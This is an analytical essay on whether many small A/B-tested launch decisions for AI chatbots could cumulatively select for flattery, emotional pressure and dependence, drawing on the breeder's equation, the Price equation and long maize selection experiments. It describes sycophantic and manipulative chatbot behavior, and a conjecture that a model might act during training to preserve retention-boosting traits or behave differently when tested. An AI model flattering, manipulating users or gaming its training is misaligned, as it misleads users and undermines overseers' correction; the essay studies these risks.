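# Cumulative selection across AI model launches: can many small choices for engagement add up to pressure to influence users?

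## Why many small launch decisions might add up

Companies that run AI chatbots change them often, sometimes several times in a month. A company may build several versions of an update, test them on some of its users and release the one that does best, which becomes the starting point for the next update. Repeating this process can lead to what evolutionary biologists call cumulative selection, in which a preference too weak to matter in one round may matter a good deal after thirty, as long as each round keeps some of what earlier rounds gained. With chatbots, the preference is often for whatever keeps people using the product. Good answers keep people using it, but sometimes flattery and emotional pressure do too. A long series of launches might therefore push a chatbot towards flattery and emotional pressure without anybody at the company wanting it.

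### One round, and then the next

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Slingshot AI improves Ash, its mental-health chatbot. In each round, AI agents search users' conversations with the current version for recurring faults and write new system prompts, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Clinicians review the drafts, and one to three go forward. For about 48 hours, the company randomly assigns users to the current prompt or a new one and counts how many return the next day. The new prompt with the largest gain in next-day returns replaces the current one, unless it does worse on checks for safety or for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. If no new prompt beats the current one, the current one stays. The next round starts from conversations with the winning prompt.

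A *candidate* is a version that could be released at the end of a round. The *launch decision* is whether to release one candidate to all users or keep the current model. An *A/B test* informs this decision by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing what they do. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the versions.

The company usually compares *engagement*, its own measure of how often users return and how much they use the product. These measures differ between companies. Slingshot counts next-day returns. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta track both the breadth and the depth of engagement with the company's social chatbots.

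Slingshot ran eight rounds of tests on Ash, and only two gave a clear result on their own. Together, the eight rounds raised next-day returns by about 13%. The raw figure was 29%, but Zhu and colleagues lowered it because a version that wins a noisy test has usually had some luck. The 13% is an estimate combined from separate tests, because the company kept no users on the original prompt for comparison. It is still decent evidence that gains too small to confirm in a single round can add up. At Meta, Nie and colleagues aim for a small improvement in each version and expect the improvements to accumulate.

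So engagement can accumulate. It is harder to say whether *user-influencing behavior* accumulates with it, meaning behavior that keeps or changes users by flattery, emotional pressure, dependence or deception rather than by being useful. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People often will return for that reason, but they may also return because the chatbot always takes their side, and usage logs do not distinguish the two kinds of visit.

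An experiment can sometimes distinguish between users' reasons for staying in a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes one in which researchers put manipulative replies to a user's goodbye into a controlled chatbot conversation. They then tested whether people who stayed did so out of enjoyment, curiosity, guilt or anger. Anger matters here because a company that counts messages will also count those from users who stay to complain.

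### Paleka's argument

In late 2025, the AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka argued that A/B testing optimizes chatbots to keep users, whether or not anyone intends this.

The argument starts with how often these products change. Paleka counted five announced updates in October 2025 that affected Paleka's own use of ChatGPT, and 92 changes that month to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four adjustments to the tone or style of ChatGPT's "Instant" models between January 22 and March 16, 2026.

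An update rarely does only what its makers intended. A new line in a system prompt, written for a rare case, alters how the model handles every query. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a possible example. In October 2026 OpenAI revised the model behind free ChatGPT to make its replies shorter and less flattering. The revised model made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. Developers cannot foresee all such effects, so they usually test an update on a sample of users and release it only if the metrics do not worsen.

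Paleka infers that the metrics companies use are mainly user retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, along with other measures of engagement. Paleka argues that helpfulness is harder to measure than retention and less directly tied to quarterly earnings. Paleka also points to OpenAI's September 2025 purchase of Statsig, a maker of A/B testing software whose founder became OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications.

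The inference is reasonable, though it makes the practice sound more uniform than it is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists three things the company looks at in its A/B tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and usage patterns. The inclusion of measures other than usage is only mildly reassuring, since a flattering answer can get a thumbs-up as easily as it can bring a user back.

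Together, these steps act as a filter that passes updates that keep users and drops the rest. Paleka compares this to evolution. If the updates were random mutations, A/B testing would be an evolutionary algorithm that selects for retention. Paleka also compares it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it tries, in the special case where the reward is either 0 or 1. In its simplest form, a success shifts the model towards more of the same and a failure changes nothing. Similarly, an A/B test leads to a whole update being adopted if it succeeds and dropped if it fails.

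Hendrycks (2023) made an earlier and much broader claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between militaries will favor AI systems that deceive people and gain power.

The comparison with evolution is loose in one respect, because engineers write updates for a purpose rather than changing chatbots at random. That purpose may be to remove a trait that a retention filter would favor, as with the October 2026 update, or to raise engagement, which is the stated goal of Meta's social chatbots. The filter matters most for differences that nobody planned. Suppose a team builds two candidates to improve answers about cooking, and one of them happens to contradict users a little less. If that candidate keeps more users, the team will launch it, and it will also contradict users a little less about politics and medication.

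Retention can of course rise because a model has become more helpful or more capable. But helpfulness is hard to improve, and Paleka lists cheaper things a model could do:

- agree with users, leave their misconceptions alone and avoid anything that might annoy them;
- end replies with suggested follow-up questions, even after a complete answer;
- admit ignorance less often, so that the user does not go and try another model;
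- tolerate or encourage a one-sided emotional attachment to the chatbot;
- recommend a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free.

Phrasing similar to the follow-up questions did appear in a launched model. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI announced an update that cut "teaser-style phrasing" from ChatGPT's replies, with "You'll never believe…" among its examples. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say what caused the habit, so this is poor evidence that A/B tests did. It is better evidence that a company can notice and remove such a habit.

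Paleka did not think this pressure was strong, because an A/B test yields only one bit of information for each proposed update, whether to launch it or not. Paleka therefore expected that A/B testing had not shaped models much so far, but thought that OpenAI's purchase of Statsig and upcoming competition with Meta over personalized AI might be changing that.

This reservation deserves weight because launch decisions carry little information. A monthly yes-or-no decision provides at most twelve bits a year, and a test that compares three candidates with the current model provides at most two bits. These decisions also select for everything else users respond to, such as speed, accuracy and length, which leaves little information to select for flattery.

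But a bit measures how much the company learns from a test, not how much the product changes. Choosing a fawning model over a blunt one takes one bit, and so does choosing between two models that hardly differ. A handful of launches might shift flattery if the candidates vary widely in it, but a hundred will barely shift it if they don't. Breeders, who also make weak and repeated choices, estimate the total change from how strongly they select in each round and how much of the gain carries over.

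The steps also have to go in the same direction, or they cancel out. OpenAI's release notes describe two harmless changes that went in the same direction. On January 10, 2026, the company shortened the default thinking time of one of its reasoning models because users preferred faster responses. On February 3, it made another small cut, citing testing.

### Training acts on the same model

Launch decisions form a slow loop, and a much faster loop of training runs before each one. According to OpenAI, developers train an update by taking a model that has already learned from a large body of text and training it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring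 responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like the answer. The scoring and adjustment repeat a great many times before the candidate reaches its A/B test.

In a launch decision, a company accepts or rejects a finished model based on a few summary figures, without adjusting its weights. The decision can therefore only pass along behavior that a candidate already has, whereas training can produce behavior that no earlier version had. Some selection also happens between training and launch, since OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into one model for evaluation.

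Training and launch decisions can both push on the same trait, and even use the same data. A thumbs-up from a user can serve as a reward signal in training and then as a metric in the A/B test. So when a chatbot becomes more flattering after a launch, the launch decision may not be the cause. OpenAI's release of a sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case in which the effects of the two are hard to separate.

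One way to separate the effects of training and selection is to look at the candidates that lost. If the winner flattered users more than the other candidates did, selection contributed. If they all flattered users equally, the flattery came from training. Companies seldom publish their losing candidates, but Zhu and colleagues did so for the fourth round on Ash, which compared new prompts without any retraining. Under the current prompt, 2.7% of messages were sycophantic. Two of the candidates had slightly lower rates, but the third, a prompt meant to make Ash briefer, reached 13.8%. It failed the sycophancy check and could not be launched. Its retention was acceptable, however, so a team that looked only at retention would have kept it under consideration.

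### Three conditions

For a series of launches to build up pressure to influence users, three things have to be true of the same product:

1. The candidates differ in user-influencing behavior.
2. That difference goes with measured engagement, so that the more influencing candidate tends to win.
3. Later training preserves what the launch decision picked out.

If any one of these conditions fails, the series of launches can continue for years without changing the trait. Ash's fourth round shows that candidates can differ a great deal by accident.

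The link with engagement is much less certain, and Ash offers some evidence against it. In the fifth round, one of two with a clear result, the winning prompt was labeled "Honest over agreeable" and raised next-day returns by about 5% before any correction for luck. This is the opposite of what we would expect if selecting for engagement favored agreeableness. However, the label doesn't show that the prompt made Ash more honest, and people who seek out a mental-health chatbot may want more candor than people who seek out a companion. Over all eight rounds, sycophancy among the winning prompts held steady at roughly 1.6% to 2.7% of messages. The company barred any candidate that was more sycophantic, which probably explains the steadiness as much as users' preferences do.

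Paleka's comparison with evolution assumes the last condition, that selected traits carry over to the next version, because organisms inherit traits. This assumption is reasonable for a system prompt, because the winning text becomes the starting point for the next round, word for word. With models, a company may continue training the one it launched, or it may start again from a new base model with different reward signals, in which case much of what users selected could disappear. Even then, some habits may survive. Nie and colleagues draw training data for each new version from users' conversations with the deployed one, so a habit can reach the next model through the data even if none of the old weights do.

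## How the response to repeated selection is calculated

Animal breeders use the strength of selection and the share of the parents' advantage that offspring inherit to predict how much a herd will change in one generation. With a few changes, the same calculation predicts the shift over a series of launches. Companies have not published the numbers required, so every value for chatbots below is illustrative. The calculation still shows which quantities would have to be large for weak selection to matter.

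### The breeder's equation

The basic formula comes from Jay Lush, who taught animal breeding at Iowa State University from 1930 to 1966. According to *Jay Lush*, a former student's memoir published in Lohmann Information, the subject had two principles when Lush first encountered it: like produces like, and like does not always produce like. Lush quantified the extent to which like produces like.

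Suppose a farmer breeds only from the sheep with the heaviest fleeces. The *selection differential*, S, is the average fleece weight of these parents minus the average for the whole flock. If the effects of genes simply added up and nothing else affected fleeces, the lambs would beat the old flock average by S. In practice, some of the chosen sheep had heavy fleeces because they grazed on better pasture, or because they carried a lucky combination of genes that breeding breaks up. In the 1945 edition of *Animal Breeding Plans*, Lush therefore put the gain at only a fraction of S. The fraction is the variance due to the added-up effects of genes, divided by the total variance. Lush called it *heritability*, and geneticists now write it h²:

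R = h²S

Here R is the *response to selection*, the change in the average from one generation to the next. For litter size in pigs, heritability is about 0.10, so the offspring inherit only about a tenth of their parents' advantage.

The equation R = h²S comes from the line that best fits a plot of each lamb's fleece weight against the average of its two parents' weights. The slope of that line is usually h², which means that parents who exceed the flock average by one kilogram have lambs who exceed it by h² kilograms, on average. If the chosen parents exceed the flock average by an average of S, their lambs exceed it by an average of h²S. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter by Walsh and Lynch, works through a trait with a heritability of 0.3 and an average of 30. If the selected parents average 37, then S is 7, R is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, and the next generation should average 32.1.

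S mixes up two things, how choosy the breeder is and how much the animals differ. Dividing S by the trait's standard deviation, σ, leaves only the choosiness. This is the *selection intensity*, i, so that

S = iσ and R = h²iσ

If the trait follows a bell curve, i depends only on the share of animals that the breeder keeps. It is 1.27 if the breeder keeps the best quarter and 2.06 if the breeder keeps the best twentieth.

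Walsh and Lynch also give a more general form that suits launches better, in which response equals intensity times accuracy times usable variation. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder measures and the value the animal will pass on, and usable variation is the standard deviation of that value. When breeders choose each animal by its own fleece, the accuracy is h and the usable variation is hσ, so the product is again h²iσ.

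All this works best for a single generation. The usual derivation assumes that the values animals pass on follow a bell curve, but *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* points out that selection itself distorts the curve. Over long periods, the formula can greatly overestimate or underestimate the response. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that a maize experiment of more than 100 generations made much more progress than anyone could have predicted at the start.

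### When the trait that changes is not the one selected

A company that selects AI models for engagement may also select for flattery without intending to. Similarly, when breeders select animals for one trait, other traits almost always change too (Bohren, Hill and Robertson, 1966, *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*). The change in the other traits is called the *correlated response*.

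Bohren and colleagues already called the theory of such responses well known, and pointed to a 1960 review by the geneticist Douglas Falconer. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande gave a general form that covers any number of traits at once. While geneticists usually cite Falconer and Mackay's textbook for the single-trait equation, they cite Lande for the version with several traits, as *Climate change and timing of avian breeding and migration* does. For two traits, Lande's equation gives the change in the first as

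R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Each β is a selection gradient, which is how much an animal's relative reproductive success rises with one more unit of that trait when the other trait stays the same. G₁₁ is the heritable variance of the first trait, and G₁₂ is the heritable covariance of the two traits, which measures how much they vary together in what parents pass on.

Now let the breeder select only on the second trait. Then β₁ is zero, and all that remains is G₁₂β₂. Writing this with the selection intensity gives the form familiar from Falconer's textbooks:

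R₁ = i × h₂ × r × σ₁

In this formula i is the selection intensity on the second trait, h₂ is the square root of that trait's heritability, r is the correlation between the heritable values of the two traits, and σ₁ is the standard deviation of the first trait's heritable values. The product h₂r measures how accurately the second trait, which the breeder selects on, predicts the first.

A trait can rise even if it does nothing for reproduction. If the faster of two candidate chatbots also flatters more, flattery will rise even if users return only for the speed. Walsh and Lynch therefore warn that the difference between selected animals and the rest does not reveal which trait selection favored. Finding that out requires holding the other traits constant, which for a chatbot would mean testing versions that differ only in flattery.

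The other consequence limits the effect. If two traits go together in the parents but not in what the parents pass on, selecting for one doesn't change the other in the next generation. For example, the chatbot that users prefer might flatter them only because of a line in its system prompt. If the company deletes that line before building the next version, the new version won't inherit the flattery.

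Paleka, in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, suggests correlated responses that would be harder to notice than flattery. A model that avoids recommending its maker's competitors to users might also, when asked to write an app that uses a language model, choose its maker's model over a better or cheaper one. A model that prolongs conversations might teach a student less per session, so that the student comes back more often. Paleka offers these as possibilities, by analogy with experiments in which training a model in one bad habit produced others. Both would be examples of a large r between traits that look unrelated.

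### How launches differ from herds

When a team launches one candidate chatbot and discards the rest, all of the winner's traits carry forward together, so the process is closer to cloning than to sexual reproduction. For clones, the breeder's equation uses broad-sense heritability, which counts all genetic effects, not only additive ones, so the response in one generation is at least as large as with sexual reproduction. But selecting among clones soon uses up the differences between them, as Walsh and Lynch explain, and only mutation can supply new ones.

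After each launch, developers deliberately introduce new differences by writing new prompts or training new variants, so the variation available to selection depends on what they try. A team that explores different personalities will produce candidates that differ widely in warmth and deference, while a team fixing a calculator bug may produce none that do. Developers can also combine separate adjustments into one model, as OpenAI does. This is a rough substitute for mating.

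A launch team also has far fewer candidates than a breeder. It may keep one model out of three, while a breeder may keep twelve ears of maize out of sixty. Chance therefore plays a much larger part, and there are too few candidates to check whether their traits follow a bell curve. *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* notes that the breeder's equation strictly applies only within one population, with the same correlation throughout. Three models from different training runs may not meet that condition, although three prompts for the same model plausibly do.

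### The expected gain from one launch

With those reservations, the correlated response for a launch is

g = iρσ

where g is the expected gain in the user-influencing trait from one launch. The symbol σ now stands for the standard deviation of that trait among the candidates a team might build. The correlation among those candidates between measured engagement and the trait is ρ, which takes the place of the breeder's accuracy.

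The selection intensity depends on how many candidates are compared. If their measured engagement follows a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. Going from three candidates to ten therefore less than doubles the intensity.

Often there is only one candidate, which must beat the current model. Suppose that such updates are as likely to lower measured engagement as to raise it. Half of them fail, and the current model stays in place. Those that succeed average 0.80 standard deviations above the current model, so the average over all attempts is 0.40. Even a team that only checks that its metrics go up, without comparing alternatives, therefore selects with about half the intensity of a team that picks the best of three. If the best of three must also beat the current model, as in the rounds on Ash,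 the intensity rises slightly, to about 0.89.

A correlation of 0.2 is weak. A tendency to influence users would account for only 4% of the variance in measured engagement among candidates. With three candidates, g is 0.85 × 0.2 × σ, or 0.17σ, so a single launch would be expected to move the trait by about a sixth of the typical difference between a candidate and the average.

Many companies decide what to launch by combining several metrics into one score, and ρ is then the correlation between the trait and that score. Breeders call selecting on a combined score index selection, and they can give a trait a negative weight in the index. A company that subtracts enough points for sycophancy can push ρ below zero even if its users like flattery.

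### Noise in the A/B test

An A/B test measures engagement with error, because the users who happen to get one version differ from those who get another. The noise has nothing to do with the candidates' traits, so it weakens the correlation:

ρ = ρ₀ × √(V / (V + N))

Here ρ₀ is the correlation between the trait and true engagement, V is the variance of true engagement among candidates, and N is the variance of the noise. Noise doesn't change the selection intensity, because one candidate always ranks first, but it makes ranking first weaker evidence of high true engagement.

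If the true correlation is 0.4 and the noise has three times the variance of the real differences, the square root is √(1/4), or one half, and ρ is 0.2. With four times as many users in the test, the noise variance falls to a quarter of its previous value and ρ rises to 0.30. With unlimited users, ρ would reach 0.4. So a company that runs larger tests also selects more strongly for any influencing trait that rises with engagement, unless it changes what it measures.

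Breeders reduce noise by measuring each animal several times. Walsh and Lynch simulated twenty individuals with a heritability of 0.1 and picked the best five, first on one measurement each and then on the average of five. The chosen five beat the average by 11.2 units on one measurement but by only 5.4 on five, because repeated measurement removes much of the luck. Yet the expected response rose from 1.12 units to 1.50. Noise therefore exaggerates the winners' advantage while making selection less effective. The exaggeration is called the winner's curse, and anyone who estimates gains from winning tests has to correct for it.

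Greater precision can take more time, however. In another of the textbook's examples, breeders can choose males by their own records, or wait a year longer and choose them by their offspring's records. With two offspring per male, using the males' own records gives almost twice as much progress per year. The two methods give equal progress with twelve offspring per male, and with very many, using the offspring's records gives one and a half times as much.

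The same trade-off applies to A/B tests, where frequent tests with smaller samples can move a trait faster than rare tests with larger ones. Suppose the company in the example above gets its fourfold sample by running each test four times as long, and therefore launches a quarter as often. Each launch moves the trait one and a half times as far, but the total shift over a year falls by more than half, as long as nothing is lost between launches.

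### Carrying the gain forward

Launches also differ from breeding in what happens to past gains. In breeding, offspring inherit only a fraction of their parents' advantage, set by heritability, but later generations largely keep that fraction because it is genetic. Developers may retrain a chatbot between launches, which can erode the gains from all earlier launches.

*Carry-over*, c, is the share of the accumulated shift still present in the next round's candidates. After one launch the expected shift is g. Retraining leaves cg of it, and the second launch adds another g, for a total of g + cg. After T launches the total is g(1 + c + c² + … + c^(T−1)), which adds up to

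g(1 − c^T) / (1 − c)

or simply gT if c is 1 and nothing is lost.

The table below uses three candidates per launch and a ρ of 0.2. The shifts are in standard deviations of the influencing trait among candidates.

| Carry-over c | After 1 launch | After 5 | After 15 | After 30 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 2.5 | 5.1 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

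Fifteen launches shift the trait by about 2.5 standard deviations if everything carries over. If the candidates follow a bell curve, the average model at the end is more flattering than over 99% of the models the team might have built at the start. The shift is 1.3 standard deviations with a carry-over of 0.9 and 0.34 with a carry-over of 0.5. At 0.5, fifty more launches would not noticeably increase the shift.

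The last case levels off because the loss grows with the shift while the gain stays the same. At a shift of 0.34, retraining removes half, or 0.17, and the next launch adds 0.17 back. In general, the shift stops growing at g/(1 − c). *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes the same balance in genetics. Harmful mutations keep arising and selection removes them, and in the simplest model their frequency settles at the mutation rate divided by the strength of selection against them.

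So a long history of weak selection adds up in the way the comparison with evolution suggests only when carry-over is very close to 1. With a carry-over of 0.5, only the last two or three launches have much effect, and a company that launched weekly for ten years would accumulate barely more gain than one that launched five times. With a carry-over of 0.9, a gain loses half its size in about seven launches.

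Carry-over might also depend on how the model acts during training. Paleka points out that language models know roughly how companies train and deploy them. A model that knew it would reach production only if it did well in A/B tests might act during training to preserve whatever keeps users. Paleka cites an experiment in which a model acted to influence its training, but it did so to preserve other goals, so the claim about retention remains a conjecture.

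### When the shift vanishes or reverses

If ρ is zero, so is g, and launches will still move the trait at random but in no consistent direction. If ρ is negative, everything in the table changes sign. For example, with a ρ of −0.2 and full carry-over, fifteen launches would make the chatbot 2.5 standard deviations less influencing. Users would make ρ negative if they dropped a chatbot because they noticed it flattering them. The success of the "Honest over agreeable" prompt for Ash weakly suggests that some users may behave this way, but it is only one launch.

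The correlation can also change as the trait changes. If a little extra warmth keeps users but a lot drives them away, ρ will fall towards zero over successive launches, and the shift would then stop even with perfect carry-over.

The spread among candidates, σ, can also shrink when a check bars the most flattering candidates or a team runs out of new ideas about tone. Suppose σ falls by a tenth after each launch and each shift carries over in full. The total shift after fifteen launches is then 1.3 of the original standard deviations, the same as with a constant σ and a carry-over of 0.9. Lush expected selection to narrow the variation in herds very slowly, and in large fruit-fly experiments the total response after fifty generations was still about forty times the response in the first. The variation among AI candidates may not last as long, because it depends on what product teams choose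 to build.

A shift in standard deviations can also sound larger than it is. Walsh and Lynch compare two traits with a standard deviation of 2, one with an average of 10 and the other with an average of 100. A shift of one standard deviation raises the first by 20% and the second by 2%. Similarly, if the share of flattering replies has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points among candidates, a shift of 2.5 standard deviations is a quarter of a point, too small to notice, but with a standard deviation of 4 points the same shift is 10 points. Ash's fourth round, where sycophancy ranged from under 3% to almost 14% of messages, suggests that a spread that large is plausible for unfiltered candidates.

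The table shows averages over many imaginary companies, and a single company could end up far from them. Each launched candidate's influencing trait differs from the candidate average by roughly one standard deviation in either direction, almost entirely for reasons unrelated to engagement. Over fifteen launches with full carry-over, these chance differences add up to a standard deviation of about 3.8, larger than the expected shift of 2.5. About a quarter of such companies would therefore end with a chatbot that is *less* influencing than the one they started with, despite steady selection in the other direction. After sixty launches, fewer than one in ten would, because the expected shift grows in proportion to the number of launches while the chance differences grow only with its square root. Fifteen versions of one product are therefore a weak test of whether selection of this strength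 exists.

### The Price equation

The carry-over model assumes that training only erodes what launches gain. Training can also add to the trait, and a more general formula keeps the two sources apart. The population geneticist George Price derived it around 1970, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The left side is the change in the average of a trait z from one generation to the next. Each parent's fitness, w, is its contribution to the next generation relative to the average parent's, so w averages 1. The first term on the right is the change due to selection. It is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the change due to transmission, where Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its own offspring, and E is an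 average weighted by fitness.

The new average of z is the average of w(z + Δz), because each parent contributes offspring in proportion to w. The change in the average is this value minus the old average of z. The part of the change without Δz is the average of wz minus the average of z, which equals the covariance of w and z because w averages 1.

For example, if three candidates score 0, 1 and 2 on a scale of flattery, their average is 1. The company launches the third, which gives it a fitness of 3 and the other two a fitness of 0. The covariance is (0 + 0 + 3 × 2)/3 − 1 = +1, which is the launched candidate's score minus the average. Later training lowers flattery by 0.7, so the next round's candidates average 1.3. The second term is −0.7, and the net change is +0.3.

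The breeder's equation is a special case in which S is the first term and transmission always removes the same fraction of S, 1 − h². In the example, transmission removed 70% of the gain, which corresponds to a heritability of 0.3.

The second term can also push towards influence. Suppose the three candidates all score 1, so choosing between them doesn't affect flattery, and training then adds 0.3 because its reward signals favor answers that users like. The net change is again +0.3. Comparing only the launched versions would show the same rise in both cases, although selection caused all of it in one case and none in the other. A chatbot's drift towards flattery over many versions therefore doesn't prove that launch decisions favored flattery. Telling the cases apart requires the losing candidates' scores and the winner's scores before and after the next round of training.

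In biology, too, change within a lineage can have its own direction. Frank gives the example of yeast cells whose mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, have lost part of their DNA. The shortened DNA copies itself faster and can take over inside a cell, even though it makes the yeast less fit. The balance between the terms depends partly on how many rounds of change happen within a lineage for each round of selection between lineages. The more rounds there are, the more the change within lineages tends to dominate. For chatbots, this favors training, which goes through a great many steps between two launches.

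With human products, the second term also includes whatever people change on purpose. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies the Price equation to things that people edit together, and treats their non-random modifications as a source of change separate from selection. When an engineer rewrites a prompt before testing any candidates, the resulting change belongs in this term, whether the rewrite makes the prompt blunter or makes it warmer to raise engagement.

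The Price equation can help decide what to measure across launches, but it cannot forecast the next version, as the model with i, ρ, σ and c attempts to do. Critics have called the equation empty because it follows from definitions and would hold whatever happened. It has been compared to a footballer's plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but replies that the footballer's answer is exactly what a child learning the game needs to hear.

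The equation also makes Paleka's two comparisons, with evolution and with reinforcement learning, more exact. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to write natural selection and common training algorithms in one form:

change = Mf + b + noise

The force, f, is the slope of performance against each trait. The metric, M, rescales the force, and in natural selection it consists of the variances and covariances of the traits. The bias, b, covers changes from other sources, such as the momentum that some training algorithms keep from earlier steps. For launches, f is how steeply engagement rises with each trait, M describes how the candidates vary, and b covers the changes that training and engineers make between launches. We can't infer the size of the effect from this shared form, and a launch decision may be a very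 weak learning algorithm.

### What a few bits can do

Paleka's main reservation is that this selection is weak, because an A/B test provides only one bit per proposed update. Choosing one of three candidates provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Fifteen such choices provide at most 24 bits, enough to single out one of about 14 million possible sequences of winners. By comparison, a page of text contains thousands of bits, and a large model's weights take up billions.

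Very little of even those 24 bits concerns influence. With a ρ of 0.2, choosing among three candidates at a launch conveys at most 0.09 bits about how much each of them flatters, or at most 1.3 bits over all fifteen launches. The same launches can still produce the expected shift of 2.5 standard deviations in the table, because choosing a direction on a single scale takes hardly any information and the size of the shift comes from the differences that developers built into the candidates. But selection with so little information is unreliable, and a quarter of companies end up with less flattering chatbots.

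A few bits are therefore enough to shift one broad trait that already varies, such as warmth, deference, response length or readiness to ask a follow-up question, but not to specify a complex new strategy. Such a strategy might involve a chatbot that works out which users are lonely, waits until late evening, mentions a worry they confided weeks ago, and behaves differently when it suspects a test. Each part would need its own selection, and some parts would attract no users until the others were in place. English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so 24 bits would barely cover the first four or five words of that description.

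The one-bit objection succeeds on this point, and it counts against any claim that launch decisions alone could produce sophisticated manipulation. But launch decisions can still select manipulation that training has already produced. If one of three candidate models has an elaborate way of keeping users, 1.6 bits are enough to select it for launch.

The limit also applies only to the launch decision. Slingshot and Meta use conversations with the deployed version to build the next one. A single conversation can contain more information than a hundred launch decisions, and some of it concerns what made the user stay.

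## Long selection programs in maize, chickens and dairy cattle

A maize experiment that began in Illinois in 1896 shows how far a trait can move when people select for it directly over many generations. Commercial chicken and dairy breeding is closer to the case of chatbots, because some of the most troubling changes were in traits that breeders had not selected for. If a company selects chatbots for engagement, flattery may change as a side effect, as cows' fertility did when farmers selected for milk.

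### A century of choosing ears of maize

Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, wanted to know whether breeding could change the composition of maize kernels. *Phenotypic response to selection for protein in maize kernels* (Heller, 2018) reports that Hopkins analyzed 163 ears of one variety, Burr's White, and used the most extreme ears to found four lines, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Burr's White was open-pollinated, so its plants exchanged pollen freely and differed genetically. In each generation, researchers analyzed the ears of a line and planted seed from about one in five.

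At the start, a kilogram of kernels contained 47 grams of oil. Dudley reports that the high-oil and low-oil lines differed by 47 grams after ten generations and by 141 grams after 61. The latter difference is 34 times the phenotypic standard error of the original population, which is roughly how far a typical ear of Burr's White was from the average. The high-oil line had risen by about 24 standard errors and the low-oil line had fallen by about 10. Both were outside the range of any unselected maize.

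The high-oil line gained 2.2 grams per kilogram in each of the first nine generations and was still gaining 1.6 grams per generation in generations 59 to 100. Over roughly the same period its *realized heritability*, the gain divided by the selection differential, fell from 0.50 to 0.08. Dividing the gains by the heritabilities shows why progress slowed so little: the selection differential must have grown from about 4 grams to about 20. As the line became oilier, its ears differed more from one another in absolute terms, so the best fifth stood further above the rest. A study of the first 28 generations had already found this widening in both high lines. So although the spread among candidates may shrink over a series of launches, it can also grow.

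The low lines stopped responding by about generation 76. Oil content cannot fall below zero, and Heller notes that the low-oil line eventually had too little oil for the usual method to detect. Both low lines also germinated poorly. The low-protein line leveled off at around 5% protein. In *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals*, Hill (2008) takes this to be near the minimum for a viable seed.

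It is less clear whether the high lines have stopped rising. Dudley describes trials that compared generations under the same conditions. In these, the high-protein line rose from 228 grams of protein per kilogram in generation 67 to 269 in generation 99. But Heller finds no upward trend in the line's yearly averages since 1978. Weather, fertilizer and measuring instruments affect those averages, so the trials are better evidence for the years they cover. Selection for high oil ended after the 2010 crop, which averaged 206 grams of oil per kilogram, compared with 218 in 2000.

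### Where the variation came from

The maize lines started from a small stock of seed. By the seventeenth generation, every plant in a line descended through its mothers from a single founding ear, although many other plants had contributed pollen. Surprisingly, this small stock supported a century of change.

Most of the explanation is that many genes affect oil and protein, and the variants that raise them were uncommon at first. Dudley estimated 69 effective genetic factors for oil and 173 for protein, based on the first 90 generations. The favorable variants started at frequencies of perhaps 20% to 25% for oil and 24% to 37% for protein.

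A simplified example shows why selection can move a trait further when the favored variants start out rare. Suppose that 50 genes affect oil equally, that each plant has two copies of each gene, and that a fifth of all copies are the high-oil variant. The average plant then has 20 high-oil copies out of a possible 100, with a standard deviation of 4. A plant with all 100 would be 20 standard deviations above the average, while a plant with none would be only 5 below it. Hardly any plant in the first field would have more than 35. But as selection makes the high-oil variants more common, plants with 50 and then 80 high-oil copies become ordinary, even though no new variant has appeared. The example also fits the finding that the high-oil line moved much further than the low-oil line.

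Genetic mapping supports this account. Laurie, Chasalow and colleagues crossed the two oil lines at generation 70, let the descendants mate at random for ten generations and derived 500 new lines from them (*The genetic architecture of response to long-term artificial selection for oil concentration*, 2004). They found about 50 regions of the genome with small effects on oil concentration, which together accounted for about half of the genetic variance. In about a fifth of these regions, the variant from the high-oil line lowered oil. Some of these variants had probably become common in that line by chance, or because they sat close to variants that raised oil on the same chromosome.

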